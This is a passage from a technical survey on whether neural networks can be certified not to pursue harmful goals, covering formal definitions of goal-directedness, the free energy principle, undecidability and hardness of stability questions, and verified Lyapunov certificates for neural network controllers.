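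The average can also hide rare behavior. A system might choose between two actions at random in 999 of 1,000 equally likely situations and always choose the harmful one in the other. Its score for causing that harm would be at most 0.69/1,000, or about 0.0007. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behavior becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable. A certificate would therefore have to bound the score in each situation, not just on average.

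### Beliefs and goals as interpretations of states

MacDermott's score uses only behavior, whereas an energy function is defined on internal states. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, developed a test for internal states. An interpretation map assigns each state of a machine a belief, which is a probability distribution over a hidden variable. The interpretation also includes a model of how the hidden variable changes and produces inputs. It is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's belief is the one Bayes' rule gives.

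One example is a counter that stores d, the number of heads minus the number of tails in a series of coin flips. We can interpret d as a belief about whether the coin lands heads two thirds of the time or tails two thirds of the time, with odds of 2ᵈ to 1 for heads. Each head doubles the odds and each tail halves them, as Bayes' rule requires. But odds of 3ᵈ to 1 are just as consistent if the two possible biases are three quarters instead of two thirds, and the counter works the same way under both interpretations, so its workings don't favor either.

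An object that settles passively can also be a consistent reasoner. Suppose that each minute a thermometer's reading y moves halfway to the surrounding temperature s. If s is constant, (y − s)² falls to a quarter of its value each minute, so it is a Lyapunov function. A Bayesian reasoner would use exactly the same rule to update its best estimate of a randomly drifting temperature if its measurements were noisy and the variance of the drift per minute were half the variance of the noise.

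*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) gives conditions under which a machine can be interpreted as pursuing a goal. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the true state of the world is partly hidden and actions earn rewards. A machine counts as solving one if its states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs and its output is always the best action given its current belief. In the paper's worked example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that a hidden variable equals 1. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. Neither the hidden variable nor the reward has to exist outside the interpretation, so a machine can meet these conditions even if the POMDP is nothing like its real environment.

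Anyone who knows a machine's internal rule can in principle check a proposed interpretation of this kind and get a definite yes or no, which seems to be what a certificate needs. For some machines with finitely many states, such as those where every input can take the machine from any state to any other, Virgo and colleagues can rule out all interpretations except trivial ones, in which the beliefs carry no information. A deterministic network doesn't meet that example condition, whether or not it has an energy function.

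It is impossible to rule out every goal for a deterministic system. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every deterministic system is the unique best solution to some problem. One such problem is set in a world where success becomes permanently impossible as soon as the system does anything other than what it actually does. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a goal would ever help to explain a real system, but they have no formal criterion for which goals are better explanations, and without one every deterministic network counts as having a goal.

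An exact definition has the opposite problem when we apply it to one particular goal. Biehl and Virgo require perfect Bayesian updating and the best action every time. A network that pursued a harmful goal but made one mistake in a million would not meet their definition, so proving that a network doesn't meet it would not rule out pursuit of that goal. A certificate would also have to exclude networks that pursue the goal imperfectly.

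### The free energy principle

According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, certain physical systems look as if they infer the causes of their sensations simply because they keep their form while random forces act on them. If this is right, descending a certain energy function amounts to inference.

The argument begins with a system whose states x have a stable long-run probability distribution p(x). The surprise of a state is I(x) = −log p(x), so rare states have high surprise. In the simplest case, the average motion is

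dx/dt = (Q − Γ) ∇I(x),

where Γ measures the strength of the random forces and Q describes solenoidal flow, a circulation that leaves surprise unchanged. If we leave out the random forces themselves, then

dI/dt = −∇I · Γ∇I ≤ 0,

so surprise is a Lyapunov function.

Next, we divide the states into external states, internal states, and a boundary between them called a Markov blanket. Once we know the state of the blanket, the internal states tell us nothing more about the external ones. Each blanket state then goes with a typical internal state and with a distribution over external states. We can interpret the internal state as a belief that approximates this distribution, much as an interpretation map would. The internal states appear to move so as to reduce the variational free energy, which Levine writes as

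F = (mismatch between the belief and the correct Bayesian answer) + (surprise at the observation).

The mismatch is never negative, so F is an upper bound on the surprise.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) object to the argument's assumptions in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* They point out that the argument needs the right pattern of influences, a Markov blanket, and separated solenoidal flows, and that none of these guarantees the others. Among the linear systems they analyzed, those with both a blanket and separated flows were extremely specialized and usually lacked the one-way influences we would expect between an organism and its surroundings.

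A system with one external, one blanket and one internal variable shows why. Each variable receives its own independent random force, and there is no direct circulation between the internal and external variables. The external variable then directly influences the internal one with strength q × r, where q is the circulation between the internal and blanket variables and r is the statistical link between the blanket and external variables. Unless q or r is zero, this influence exists even though the Markov blanket is intact. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) concludes that the step from surprise to free energy seems to require all circulation between the groups to vanish, and calls this an "extremely strong condition".

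Defenders have conceded part of this. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), a reply to earlier criticism by Biehl and others, Friston, Da Costa and Parr acknowledged that early formulations had not made the condition on solenoidal flow explicit. They argued that the critics' counterexamples did not violate the theorem's assumptions, and that systems with short-range interactions, such as cells, may often meet the condition. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) makes a similar case in answer to Aguilera and colleagues and extends it to nonlinear systems. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replies that the absence of circulation was never a strict test of what counts as a system. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) suggests that the extra circulation might also be harmless, since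 it does not move the minima.

Circulation can undermine the argument even if it leaves the minima in place, because the claim is about inference, which happens on the way to the minimum, and circulation changes that path. The replies make it plausible that some systems satisfy the assumptions, but showing that a trained network does would require a separate proof. Training does not aim for a Markov blanket or for separated flows, and a network that resets after answering one question may have no long-run distribution of the required kind.

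Even for systems that satisfy the assumptions, reducing surprise does not amount to having a goal. As Levine explains, a creature that only minimized the surprise it expected would go to the most predictable place, such as a dark, quiet room. Researchers who build agents on this theory therefore add a goal distribution, which assigns high probability to the observations the agent should seek. If nearly all the probability is on a body temperature of 37°C, then being cold is surprising and the creature puts on a coat. The goal distribution plays the same role as a utility function, and its existence does not follow from the fact that surprise decreases.

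### The case against objective measurement

All these methods depend on the observer's choices. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a particular formal model fits a system.

Part of their case concerns how to specify goals. A mouse that heads for cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each of these goals would lead to different behavior in some other situation. The goal may also lie partly outside the mouse, which might recognize only something yellow and still be searching for cheese. Other arguments are mathematical. If two mice compete, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the amount of computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

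Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks do not encode goals directly and that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

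The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. A linear network's weights completely determine what it does. Unless the two tasks have the same solution, running each network on examples from both would show which task it performs well. The weights therefore contained the information, and the classifiers failed to extract it. Their failure is still a useful warning about methods that look for goals in raw weights.

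Two people who agree on a utility function, a set of variables and an environment will compute the same score for the mouse, so the score's dependence on an observer's choices is a weaker objection than it seems. A car's speed is also relative to something, usually the road, but everyone who measures it against the road gets the same speed. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as users state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

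Vague goals are also less of a problem for proofs of absence. Someone who wants to prove that a mouse will not take the cheese does not need to know whether it wants cheddar. A proof that no cheese leaves the kitchen covers every kind, though it also forbids some harmless possibilities. The argument is still right that people have to choose the outcome, and no analysis of a network alone, including its energy function, can replace that choice.

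### What each definition would need beyond the energy

The definitions differ on whether a network can settle without pursuing a goal, and on what would be required to prove that it does not pursue one. The table also includes Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which is based on internal search.

| Definition of goal-directedness | Can a settling network lack a goal? | What a certificate needs beyond the energy |
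|---|---|---|
| Converges on a target set | Only for targets other than its own resting states | A target in the outside world, and a function that covers network and surroundings |
| Optimal for some cost | Not if it descends the slope of its energy | A particular cost, and a margin by which the network falls short of the optimum |
| Adapts when its actions have different effects | Yes | A model of the possible changes and of what the network can learn about them |
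| Searches internally over options | Yes | An analysis of the algorithm that the network runs |
| Easier to predict as an agent than as a device | Yes, as a matter of probability | Agreed lists of possible agents and devices |
| Actions favor a particular outcome | Yes | An upper bound on the score in every permitted situation |
| States and actions fit a particular model and reward | Yes | The interpretation to exclude, including near misses |

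The most useful definitions of goal pursuit for a certificate start from a particular outcome, because a network can then fail the test for reasons that matter. Applying any of them requires knowing how the network's resting states determine its actions and what effects those actions have. An energy function can help with the first of these. If engineers can use it to prove that the network always reaches the same resting state for a given observation, then each observation leads to one action, and they can analyze the network as a fixed rule within a model of its surroundings.

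Bounds of this kind are also the only ones in the table that get stronger as the forbidden outcome gets broader. If engineers can prove that a heating controller never heats a room above 30°C, they have ruled out every goal that requires a hotter room, without deciding whether the controller has goals.

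## Theorems on difficulty: whether stability can be decided and minima found

To treat a settling network as a fixed rule, engineers have to prove that it settles and find its resting states. No algorithm can decide for every network whether it settles, and finding the resting states can take impractically long even if the energy function is known. These theorems concern whole classes of systems, so a proof about a single network may still be possible, especially if the network was designed to make the proof easy.

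### Decidable, enumerable and hard

A yes-or-no question about a class of systems is decidable if some algorithm finishes with the correct answer for every system in the class. It is recursively enumerable if some procedure confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is the standard example of a question that is recursively enumerable but not decidable. Running the program confirms every "yes", but Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can also recognize every program that runs forever.

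NP-hardness concerns running time. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it could be used to solve efficiently every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as fitting classes into a timetable. An NP-hard problem has no efficient algorithm unless all those problems have one (P = NP).

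### Arnold's question

In 1976 the mathematician Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm can decide if a resting state is stable. The question concerns systems dx/dt = F(x) that rest at zero, where F assigns a velocity to every state using polynomials with rational coefficients. Such an F is called a polynomial vector field.

"Stable" has two main meanings here. Zero is Lyapunov stable if trajectories stay as close to it as we like, provided they start close enough. It is globally asymptotically stable if, in addition, every trajectory converges to it. Every globally asymptotically stable system has a Lyapunov function that strictly decreases along trajectories everywhere except at zero, so testing for this kind of stability amounts to testing whether such a function exists.

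The answer is often easy to find from the linear part of F. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, nearby trajectories converge to zero exponentially fast, and if any has a positive real part, some trajectories move away. The test is inconclusive when the largest real part is zero. For example, dx/dt = −x³ and dx/dt = x³ both have a linear part of zero, but trajectories of the first converge to zero while nonzero trajectories of the second diverge to infinity.

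Arnold conjectured that no algorithm can decide these remaining cases once the degree and the number of variables are high enough, and he thought degree three and three variables might be enough. Newton da Costa and Francisco Doria later proved this for formulas that may also contain functions such as sines and exponentials, but the question for polynomials alone stayed open until 2026.

### A puzzle inside an energy function

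A partial answer came from Ahmadi (2011), in *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields*, who proved that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard for polynomials of degree three. The proof hides a logic puzzle in an energy function. The puzzle has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses with three entries each, and a solution must make exactly one entry in every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, let

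p(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ²(1 − xᵢ)² + Σ (sum of a clause's three entries − 1)²,

where the second sum runs over the clauses and a negated variable counts as 1 − xᵢ. The first sum is zero only if every variable is 0 or 1, and the second only if every clause has exactly one true entry. So p is positive everywhere unless the puzzle has a solution.

Adding a variable y then makes every term degree four, giving V(x, y) = y⁴p(x/y), and the system moves in the direction in which V decreases fastest. If the puzzle has no solution, V is positive everywhere except at zero, and every trajectory ends at zero. If it has one, V is zero along a line through that solution, and the system can rest anywhere on the line. Deciding whether the system always settles at zero therefore means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

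The energy function in this proof is known from the start and never rises, but it is hard to tell whether there is a resting state besides the intended one. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) adapts the construction to show that, for polynomials of degree four, it is also NP-hard to decide whether all trajectories that start close enough to zero avoid a given region with flat faces. For degree three, it is NP-hard to decide whether every trajectory that starts within distance 1 of zero converges to zero.

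### Stable systems without a simple certificate

In practice, engineers often fix a degree and let software search for a polynomial Lyapunov function of that degree. This can fail even for a very simple stable system. Ahmadi, Krstić and Parrilo found the example

dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y.

Here y always decays, and x grows only while y is above 1, so every trajectory ends at zero. But x can first become very large. Starting from x = 1 and y = y₀, x peaks at e^(y₀−1)/y₀, which is about 810 when y₀ = 10. A Lyapunov function has to be lower at the peak than at the start. As y₀ grows, a polynomial's value at the start grows only like a power of y₀, while its value at the peak grows exponentially, so no polynomial can be a Lyapunov function for this system. The function ln(1 + x²) + y² is one, because the logarithm grows slowly enough.

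Even when a polynomial Lyapunov function exists, its degree can be arbitrarily high, which Ahmadi showed for stable systems of degree three with only two variables. So if a search finds no certificate up to degree 20, one of higher degree may still exist.

The degree also matters for Arnold's question. Alfred Tarski's algorithm can decide any statement about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities, including whether a system has a polynomial Lyapunov function of a given degree. If every stable system had such a function, and we could calculate in advance the highest degree needed for a given system, stability would be decidable.

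### The halting problem inside a vector field

*Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, 2026) proves Arnold's conjecture for Lyapunov stability. Korda credits the results to two AI models, ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The main theorem also has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The proof starts from a program whose halting no algorithm can decide for every input. The program uses only a few counters, which it can raise by one, lower by one and test for zero. For each input n, Korda constructs a polynomial system that is Lyapunov stable if and only if the program halts on n. An algorithm that decided stability would therefore solve the halting problem for this program.

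The main obstacle is that stability concerns every trajectory, including those from states that don't represent a sensible computation. Korda solves this by running the program with a step limit. When the program reaches the limit, the machine erases everything except the limit, loads n again and restarts with the limit raised by one. If the program halts after T steps, at most T restarts can occur from any starting state, because by then the limit is large enough for the program to finish. If it never halts, the restarts never end. Counting steps instead of restarts would not work, because a nonsensical starting state might contain a countdown from a billion.

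A differential equation then imitates this machine. It holds two copies of the machine's state, and a rotating clock alternates between them. During half a turn, the second copy moves toward the successor of the state in the first, and during the other half, the first copy moves toward the second. Each value y approaches its target z according to

dy/dt = γ(z − y)³.

If Γ is the total of γ over the time available, the remaining error is at most 1/√(2Γ), however far y was from z at the start. Without the cube, the error would stay proportional to the initial distance, which could be arbitrarily large. The strength γ also increases over time, so the errors from infinitely many steps have a small sum.

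The equation also has an output, which is positive only around a restart. If the program halts, the output accumulated over time stays below a single bound for all starting states; otherwise, it grows without limit along at least one trajectory. Korda then adds variables to replace the absolute values in these rules with polynomials, and subtracts a penalty from the output whenever those variables start with wrong values.

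The last step, the lift, turns accumulated output into distance from zero. It uses a homogeneous vector field, for which F(λY) = λᴰF(Y), so the motion follows the same pattern at every distance from zero and differs only in speed. The direction of Y from zero encodes the machine's state, and the distance r follows

r(t) = r(0) × exp(accumulated output).

If the program halts, the accumulated output never exceeds some number M, so no trajectory gets farther from zero than e^M times its initial distance, and zero is stable. If the program never halts, the state can start as close to zero as we like and still reach distance 1, so zero is unstable.

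Korda also proved undecidability for systems with only five variables. The question remains open for three and four variables and is decidable for homogeneous systems with two.

### Confirming stability by search

Shortly afterwards, Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) proved in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* that the stronger kind of stability is undecidable for homogeneous fields of every odd degree from three upward, once the number of variables exceeds some large number that they do not calculate. The model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced their original results and the Lean proof in July 2026. The other degrees are easy, because eigenvalues decide degree one and homogeneous fields of even degree are never asymptotically stable. For example, under dx/dt = x², a negative state approaches zero but a positive one moves away from it.

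A change of variables reduces polynomial dynamics of high degree to degree three. If dx/dt = −x⁵, then y = x² satisfies dy/dt = 2x × (−x⁵) = −2y³. With more variables, the new variables are products of the old ones, and an additional term controls states of the new variables that match no values of the old ones.

For homogeneous systems, the "yes" answers are still within reach of a search. Ahmadi and El Khadir proved in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) that such a system is asymptotically stable exactly if it has a Lyapunov function of the form

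V(x) = p(x) / (x₁² + … + xₙ²)ʳ,

where r is a whole number and p is a polynomial whose terms all have degree 2r + 2. For each r, Tarski's algorithm can decide whether a suitable p exists. Trying r = 0, 1, 2 and so on therefore ends with a proof for every stable system.

If the system is not asymptotically stable, the search never ends. No other procedure can confirm every such case, because running it alongside the search would decide the question. For the same reason, nobody can calculate in advance how large r might have to be. A developer whose search has run for a year therefore can't tell whether it will ever find a certificate.

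The guarantee that a search will succeed does not cover every kind of stability. Shevchenko and colleagues point out that in Korda's five-variable construction, the system is stable exactly when a machine never halts. No procedure can confirm every case of non-halting, so none can confirm every case of Lyapunov stability. It is not known whether a complete search exists for asymptotic stability of non-homogeneous polynomial systems.

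### Clipped networks and one-step planners

Undecidability also affects systems that look much more like neural networks. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, builds on an earlier theorem by Blondel and others about the rule

x → sat(Ax),

where sat limits each number to the range from −1 to 1. This is a simple recurrent network whose units all update together with the weights in the matrix A. No algorithm can decide from A whether zero is globally asymptotically stable.

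Löfberg's own theorem concerns model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans ahead, carries out the first action of its plan and then plans again. In the simplest version, the next state is x′ = 2Ax + u, and the controller chooses the action u that minimizes |u|² + |x′|² while keeping every component of x′ between −1 and 1. Since u = x′ − 2Ax, this cost equals

2|x′ − Ax|² + 2|Ax|².

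The best x′ is therefore Ax limited to the permitted range, which is the network above. The controller looks one step ahead, and its objective, to get close to zero with little effort, is fully known. Yet no algorithm can decide for every A whether the controller will bring the state to zero.

### When the energy function is known

A symmetric Hopfield network that updates one unit at a time is certain to settle, so the remaining question is where. Suppose we extend the two-plan network to many plans, each worth 1, with a penalty of 2 for every conflicting pair:

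E = −Σᵢ aᵢ + 2 Σ aᵢaⱼ,

where the second sum runs over the conflicting pairs. The network rests exactly when no two chosen plans conflict and no further plan could be added. Its lowest energy belongs to the largest set of compatible plans, and finding that set is a standard NP-hard problem.

There can also be too many resting states to list. Suppose 60 plans are divided into 20 groups of three, and plans conflict only within their group. The network can rest on any combination of one plan from each group, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, resting states, all with the same energy. With 300 plans in groups of three, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A proof can cover these states without a list, because "one plan from each group" describes them all. An irregular pattern of conflicts may have no such short description.

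We can turn this into a certification problem by adding a unit z that triggers a harmful action. It has a weight of ½ to and from every plan unit and a bias of ¼ − k/2, so its input is positive exactly when at least k plans are chosen. The plan units keep their resting states, because their input without z is always at least 1 in size and z can add only ½. So z is on in some resting state exactly when k compatible plans exist. An efficient method for certifying that z is off in every resting state would therefore decide whether k compatible plans exist, which is NP-hard even though the network is small, symmetric and fully labeled.

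*On the Computational Complexity of Binary and Analog Symmetric Hopfield Nets* (Síma, Orponen and Antti-Poika, 2001) proves that finding the lowest energy is also NP-hard for networks with continuous units. For binary networks, it gives an efficient algorithm for finding an approximate minimum. An approximate minimum may be enough for someone who wants a good plan, but it may not be enough in the example above, where the harmful unit may depend on the difference between k plans and k − 1.

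Finding even one resting state can be hard. Running the network eventually reaches one, but it can take exponentially many steps, as in the networks of Goles and Martinez. An algorithm that found resting states efficiently for weights of any size could also be used to find local optima efficiently in every problem in PLS, the class of problems where a solution can be quickly checked for a better neighbor. Checking whether a given state is a resting state takes only one pass through the units.

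### Proofs for one network

These theorems are about classes of problems, whereas a developer has a single network to analyze. Ahmadi and Parrilo stress that hardness results only imply that hard cases exist when the number of variables is large, often without producing an example. The theorems give no reason to think that a particular trained network is a hard case.

Undecidability still has a consequence for individual systems: given any fixed set of sound axioms, there are particular polynomial systems whose stability can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Otherwise, a computer could decide stability for every polynomial system by going through all possible proofs until it found a proof or disproof. For asymptotic stability of homogeneous systems, the search for certificates eventually proves every stable case, so only systems that are not asymptotically stable can lack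 an answer.

Allowing a margin of error can avoid undecidability. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, ask an algorithm to answer either that the system is stable or that it becomes unstable under some numerical disturbance no larger than δ. If the states and the running time are bounded, an algorithm can always give a correct answer of this kind, so the approach suits a network with bounded activity that stops after a fixed time. However, a stable system may get the second answer if a disturbance within δ could destabilize it, and the computation can still take very long.

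Digital networks are also finite, so in principle we could check every case. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about networks that always finish their computation. There are 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits, or about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 bits, so the question is decidable but nobody could answer it by testing them all.

Designing the network so that its stability can be proved is more promising. For the clipped network, let s be the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, which computers can calculate efficiently. Clipping never increases the distance between two states, so if s is below 1, any two states get closer at every step. The network then has exactly one resting state and reaches it from every start, even if we add a fixed input before clipping. With symmetric weights and no input, this condition is also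 necessary, because otherwise a small state along the most stretched direction does not shrink. The undecidable cases therefore all have asymmetric weights.

The condition excludes every network that stores several memories as resting states, as well as some other networks that settle. A designer who can accept these exclusions gets a proof from a short calculation. Similarly, Ahmadi and Parrilo note that an efficient algorithm can decide whether a polynomial system of any degree converges exponentially fast near a resting state. Requiring exponential convergence excludes the borderline cases that make Arnold's question hard.

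Restricting the design does not always make stability decidable. Löfberg points out that an undecidable problem may become decidable for a smaller class, but stability remains undecidable even for the very special class of one-step planners. Engineers who use such controllers therefore build stability in, for example by adding a constraint on the final state of each plan. Small changes to a problem can also make it much harder. *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (Ahmadi, 2011) gives an example from uncertain linear systems. When we know only a range for each coefficient of a polynomial, checking four polynomials is enough to establish that all its roots have negative real parts, but the corresponding question about a matrix's eigenvalues is NP-hard when we know only a range for each entry.

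Melo and colleagues extend the argument for designing in a property, instead of checking for it afterward, to AI systems in general. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its outputs always meet a given nontrivial standard. But developers can start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. In one such design, a separate program called a judge checks each of a model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with an approved one. It is easy to prove that this system produces only approved outputs, because the proof assumes nothing about the model except that it always finishes. The difficulty is in building a judge that can recognize unwanted outputs.

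The guarantee also covers only one output at a time, so an agent that runs the model in a loop may still do harm through a series of approved actions, or never stop. Melo and colleagues therefore propose requiring the system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps. This would make its behavior decidable, but they acknowledge that it would not make the system aligned.

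## Engineering demonstrations: certificates for neural network controllers

Control engineering has had the most success with designing systems so that their stability is easy to prove. Researchers there train small neural networks to balance pendulums or fly drones, and then prove that the physical system stays in a safe region. The Lyapunov functions in these proofs depend on the state of the physical system, such as a pendulum's angle and velocity, so they are not energy functions of the networks. They decrease as the physical system moves under the network's control. The proofs therefore cover outcomes in the outside world, which the energy of a network's hidden activity does not measure.

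### The inequalities

Let x be the state of the physical system and u the controller's action, so that dx/dt = f(x, u). A control Lyapunov function V is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. At every other state in some region it also satisfies

min over u of ∇V(x) · f(x, u) < 0,

which means that at least one available action makes V fall. V becomes an ordinary Lyapunov function once a controller picks such an action in every state. Digital controllers act at intervals, so the condition often takes the form

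V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x),

with κ between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.1, V loses at least a tenth of its value at each step, and after 50 steps at most 0.5% of it remains.

Engineers call the target's basin of attraction its region of attraction. A proof usually covers only the part of that region where V is below some threshold ρ.

A barrier certificate is a proof based on a barrier function B, which is positive on every forbidden state. Instead of requiring that B never increase, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial, use a more permissive condition. Written with this sign for B, it is

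dB/dt ≤ −αB wherever B ≤ 0,

for some positive α. B may now rise, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. For a heating controller that must keep a room at or below 30°C, B could be the temperature minus 30. With α = 0.1 per minute, the room may warm by half a degree per minute at 25°C, by a tenth of a degree at 29°C, and not at all at 30°C.

### From a threshold to a guarantee

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained a network to balance a pendulum upright. The pendulum has a mass of 1 kg on a rod of 1 m. If θ is its angle from the upright position and ω its angular velocity, then

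dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = 9.81 sin θ + u + d,

where u is the motor's torque and d a disturbance. The disturbance consists of friction and a periodic push of up to 0.1 newton-meters, about 1% of the largest torque that gravity exerts. A second network, which has a single hidden layer of 128 units in its smallest version, computes V from θ and ω.

A program then proved that V falls at a rate of at least 0.02 times the distance from the target, for every state where V is at most 1.19 and the distance is at least 0.3. The pendulum therefore cannot leave the set where V ≤ 1.19, because V is falling everywhere on its edge. The network for V also has a built-in limit on its slope, so V is never larger than the distance from the target. Wherever V exceeds 0.3, it must then fall at a rate of at least 0.02V, and it drops from 1.19 to 0.3 in at most

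ln(1.19/0.3) / 0.02 ≈ 69 seconds.

After that, V stays at or below 0.3. Simulated pendulums that started on the edge of the set took about 10 seconds on average to get much closer to the target than this bound guarantees.

The certified set covers 72 to 75% of a box of states with angles up to 180 degrees and velocities up to 3 radians per second, depending on the number of layers in the network for V. A standard linear controller reached 23%, and an earlier neural method 29%. The controller may well balance the pendulum from some of the remaining states, though nobody has proved that it does.

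### Training a controller together with its certificate

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, trained the controller and the candidate function V together. They chose a box of states and required that every state in it meet one of two conditions. Either V is at least ρ, or V shrinks by the factor 1 − κ and the next state is still in the box. A system that starts in the box with V below ρ can then never leave this set. The training repeats the first two of these steps, and the third comes at the end:

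1. Search for counterexamples, meaning states that violate the requirement. The search starts from many random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation.
2. Adjust both networks to reduce the violations found so far, and to bring more of the desired starting states below the threshold.
3. When the search no longer finds counterexamples, run a verifier that tries to prove the requirement for the whole box.

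The design of V guarantees that it is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so the verifier doesn't need to check this.

Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout the box and then certified only the largest level set that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues illustrate the loss with a point on a plane whose two coordinates shrink by 10% at each step, with V equal to the squared distance from the center. The whole square box is safe, but the older methods certify only the largest circle inside it, which covers 79% of the area. The certified share shrinks quickly as the number of variables grows, and in six dimensions a ball fills only 8% of the cube around it.

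Yang and colleagues also certified controllers that cannot observe the full state. One flies a simplified quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, that moves in a vertical plane. The controller receives only distances to the ground from a laser sensor. A second network combines these readings with its previous estimate of the drone's state, so it has a memory, as a recurrent network does. The proof covers this memory by treating the errors in the estimate as additional state variables, which doubles the number of variables from four to eight. Of the certificates in this line of work, this one comes closest to covering both a network's hidden state and its surroundings.

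Mistakes in the verification software can invalidate a certificate. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier study's check of a six-variable aircraft model had skipped part of the box of states it was supposed to cover. After they corrected the error, the earlier method could no longer train a controller for that aircraft.

### Proving an inequality for infinitely many states

The verifier has to establish an inequality at every point of a box. The system dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = ½x² shows how this can take finitely many steps. V falls where x² − x⁴ is positive. To prove this for all x between 0.1 and 0.9, we can use the fact that on an interval from a to b, x² is at least a² and x⁴ is at most b⁴. For the whole interval, this gives only 0.01 − 0.66, which is negative and proves nothing. But the bound a² − b⁴ is positive on each of the intervals

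0.1 to 0.23, 0.23 to 0.47, 0.47 to 0.68, 0.68 to 0.82, and 0.82 to 0.9,

so five calculations prove the inequality for infinitely many points. This method is called branch-and-bound. It calculates a guaranteed bound for a region, and if the bound is too weak, it splits the region and tries again.

An interval that starts at zero fails this test however short it is, because V stops falling at the target. Verifiers therefore often leave out a small neighborhood of the target or analyze it separately.

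For neural networks, better bounds come from bound propagation, which follows straight lines instead of separate ranges through the network. Suppose we want to show that

F(x) = 1.2 + x − max(0, 2x)

is positive for x between −1 and 1. Taking the worst value of each term separately gives 1.2 − 1 − 2 = −1.8. But on this range max(0, 2x) never exceeds the line x + 1, so F(x) is at least 1.2 + x − (x + 1) = 0.2. The x cancels because the line preserves the connection between the two terms. The program α,β-CROWN, which Yang and colleagues used, applies such lines layer by layer to the whole calculation, including the controller, the equations of motion and V. Graphics processors let it examine tens of thousands of regions at once.

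Undecidability doesn't prevent verification here, because the verifier checks one proposed function on a bounded box and may stop without an answer. But the number of regions to check grows exponentially with the number of variables, which makes verification difficult. If each side of the box needs to be split into ten pieces, a system with two variables has 100 regions and one with eight has 100 million.

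### Making networks easier to verify

A controller without known counterexamples can still be hard to verify if the bounds are loose. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore included the bounds in training. Their method divides the box into regions, calculates a guaranteed upper bound on the violation in each, and adjusts the networks to lower these bounds. It splits regions that remain unproved, and the verifier starts from the final set of regions.

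The controllers were small, with eight units in each hidden layer. The table compares the results with those of Yang and colleagues. The last column gives the volume of the certified set as a fraction of the volume of the box that Shi and colleagues searched.

| System | State variables | Verification time, Yang and colleagues | Verification time, Shi and colleagues | Growth of certified volume | Share of box certified |
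|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 times | 88% |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s | 3 s | 1.1 times | 58% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | – | 2.7 s | – | 8% |
| Quadrotor, full state known | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 16 times | 1% |
| Quadrotor, laser readings only | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164 times | 0.1% |

The improvement is real, but the largest figures overstate it. In eight dimensions, a set with 164 times the volume is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. Much of the computation also moved from verification to training. With training included, the total time rose from 1.2 to 1.5 hours for the full-state quadrotor but fell from 9 to 2.8 hours for the one with laser readings. Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study by Shi and colleagues, attribute only a fivefold speedup in quadrotor verification to certified training.

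The laser-guided quadrotor also shows how quickly the amount of computation grows. Training began with 44,032 regions and ended with about 20 million, of which 94% needed no further splitting. The verifier then examined about 2.7 billion regions to complete the proof. Wei and colleagues, who also allowed for disturbances, needed about 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight state variables.

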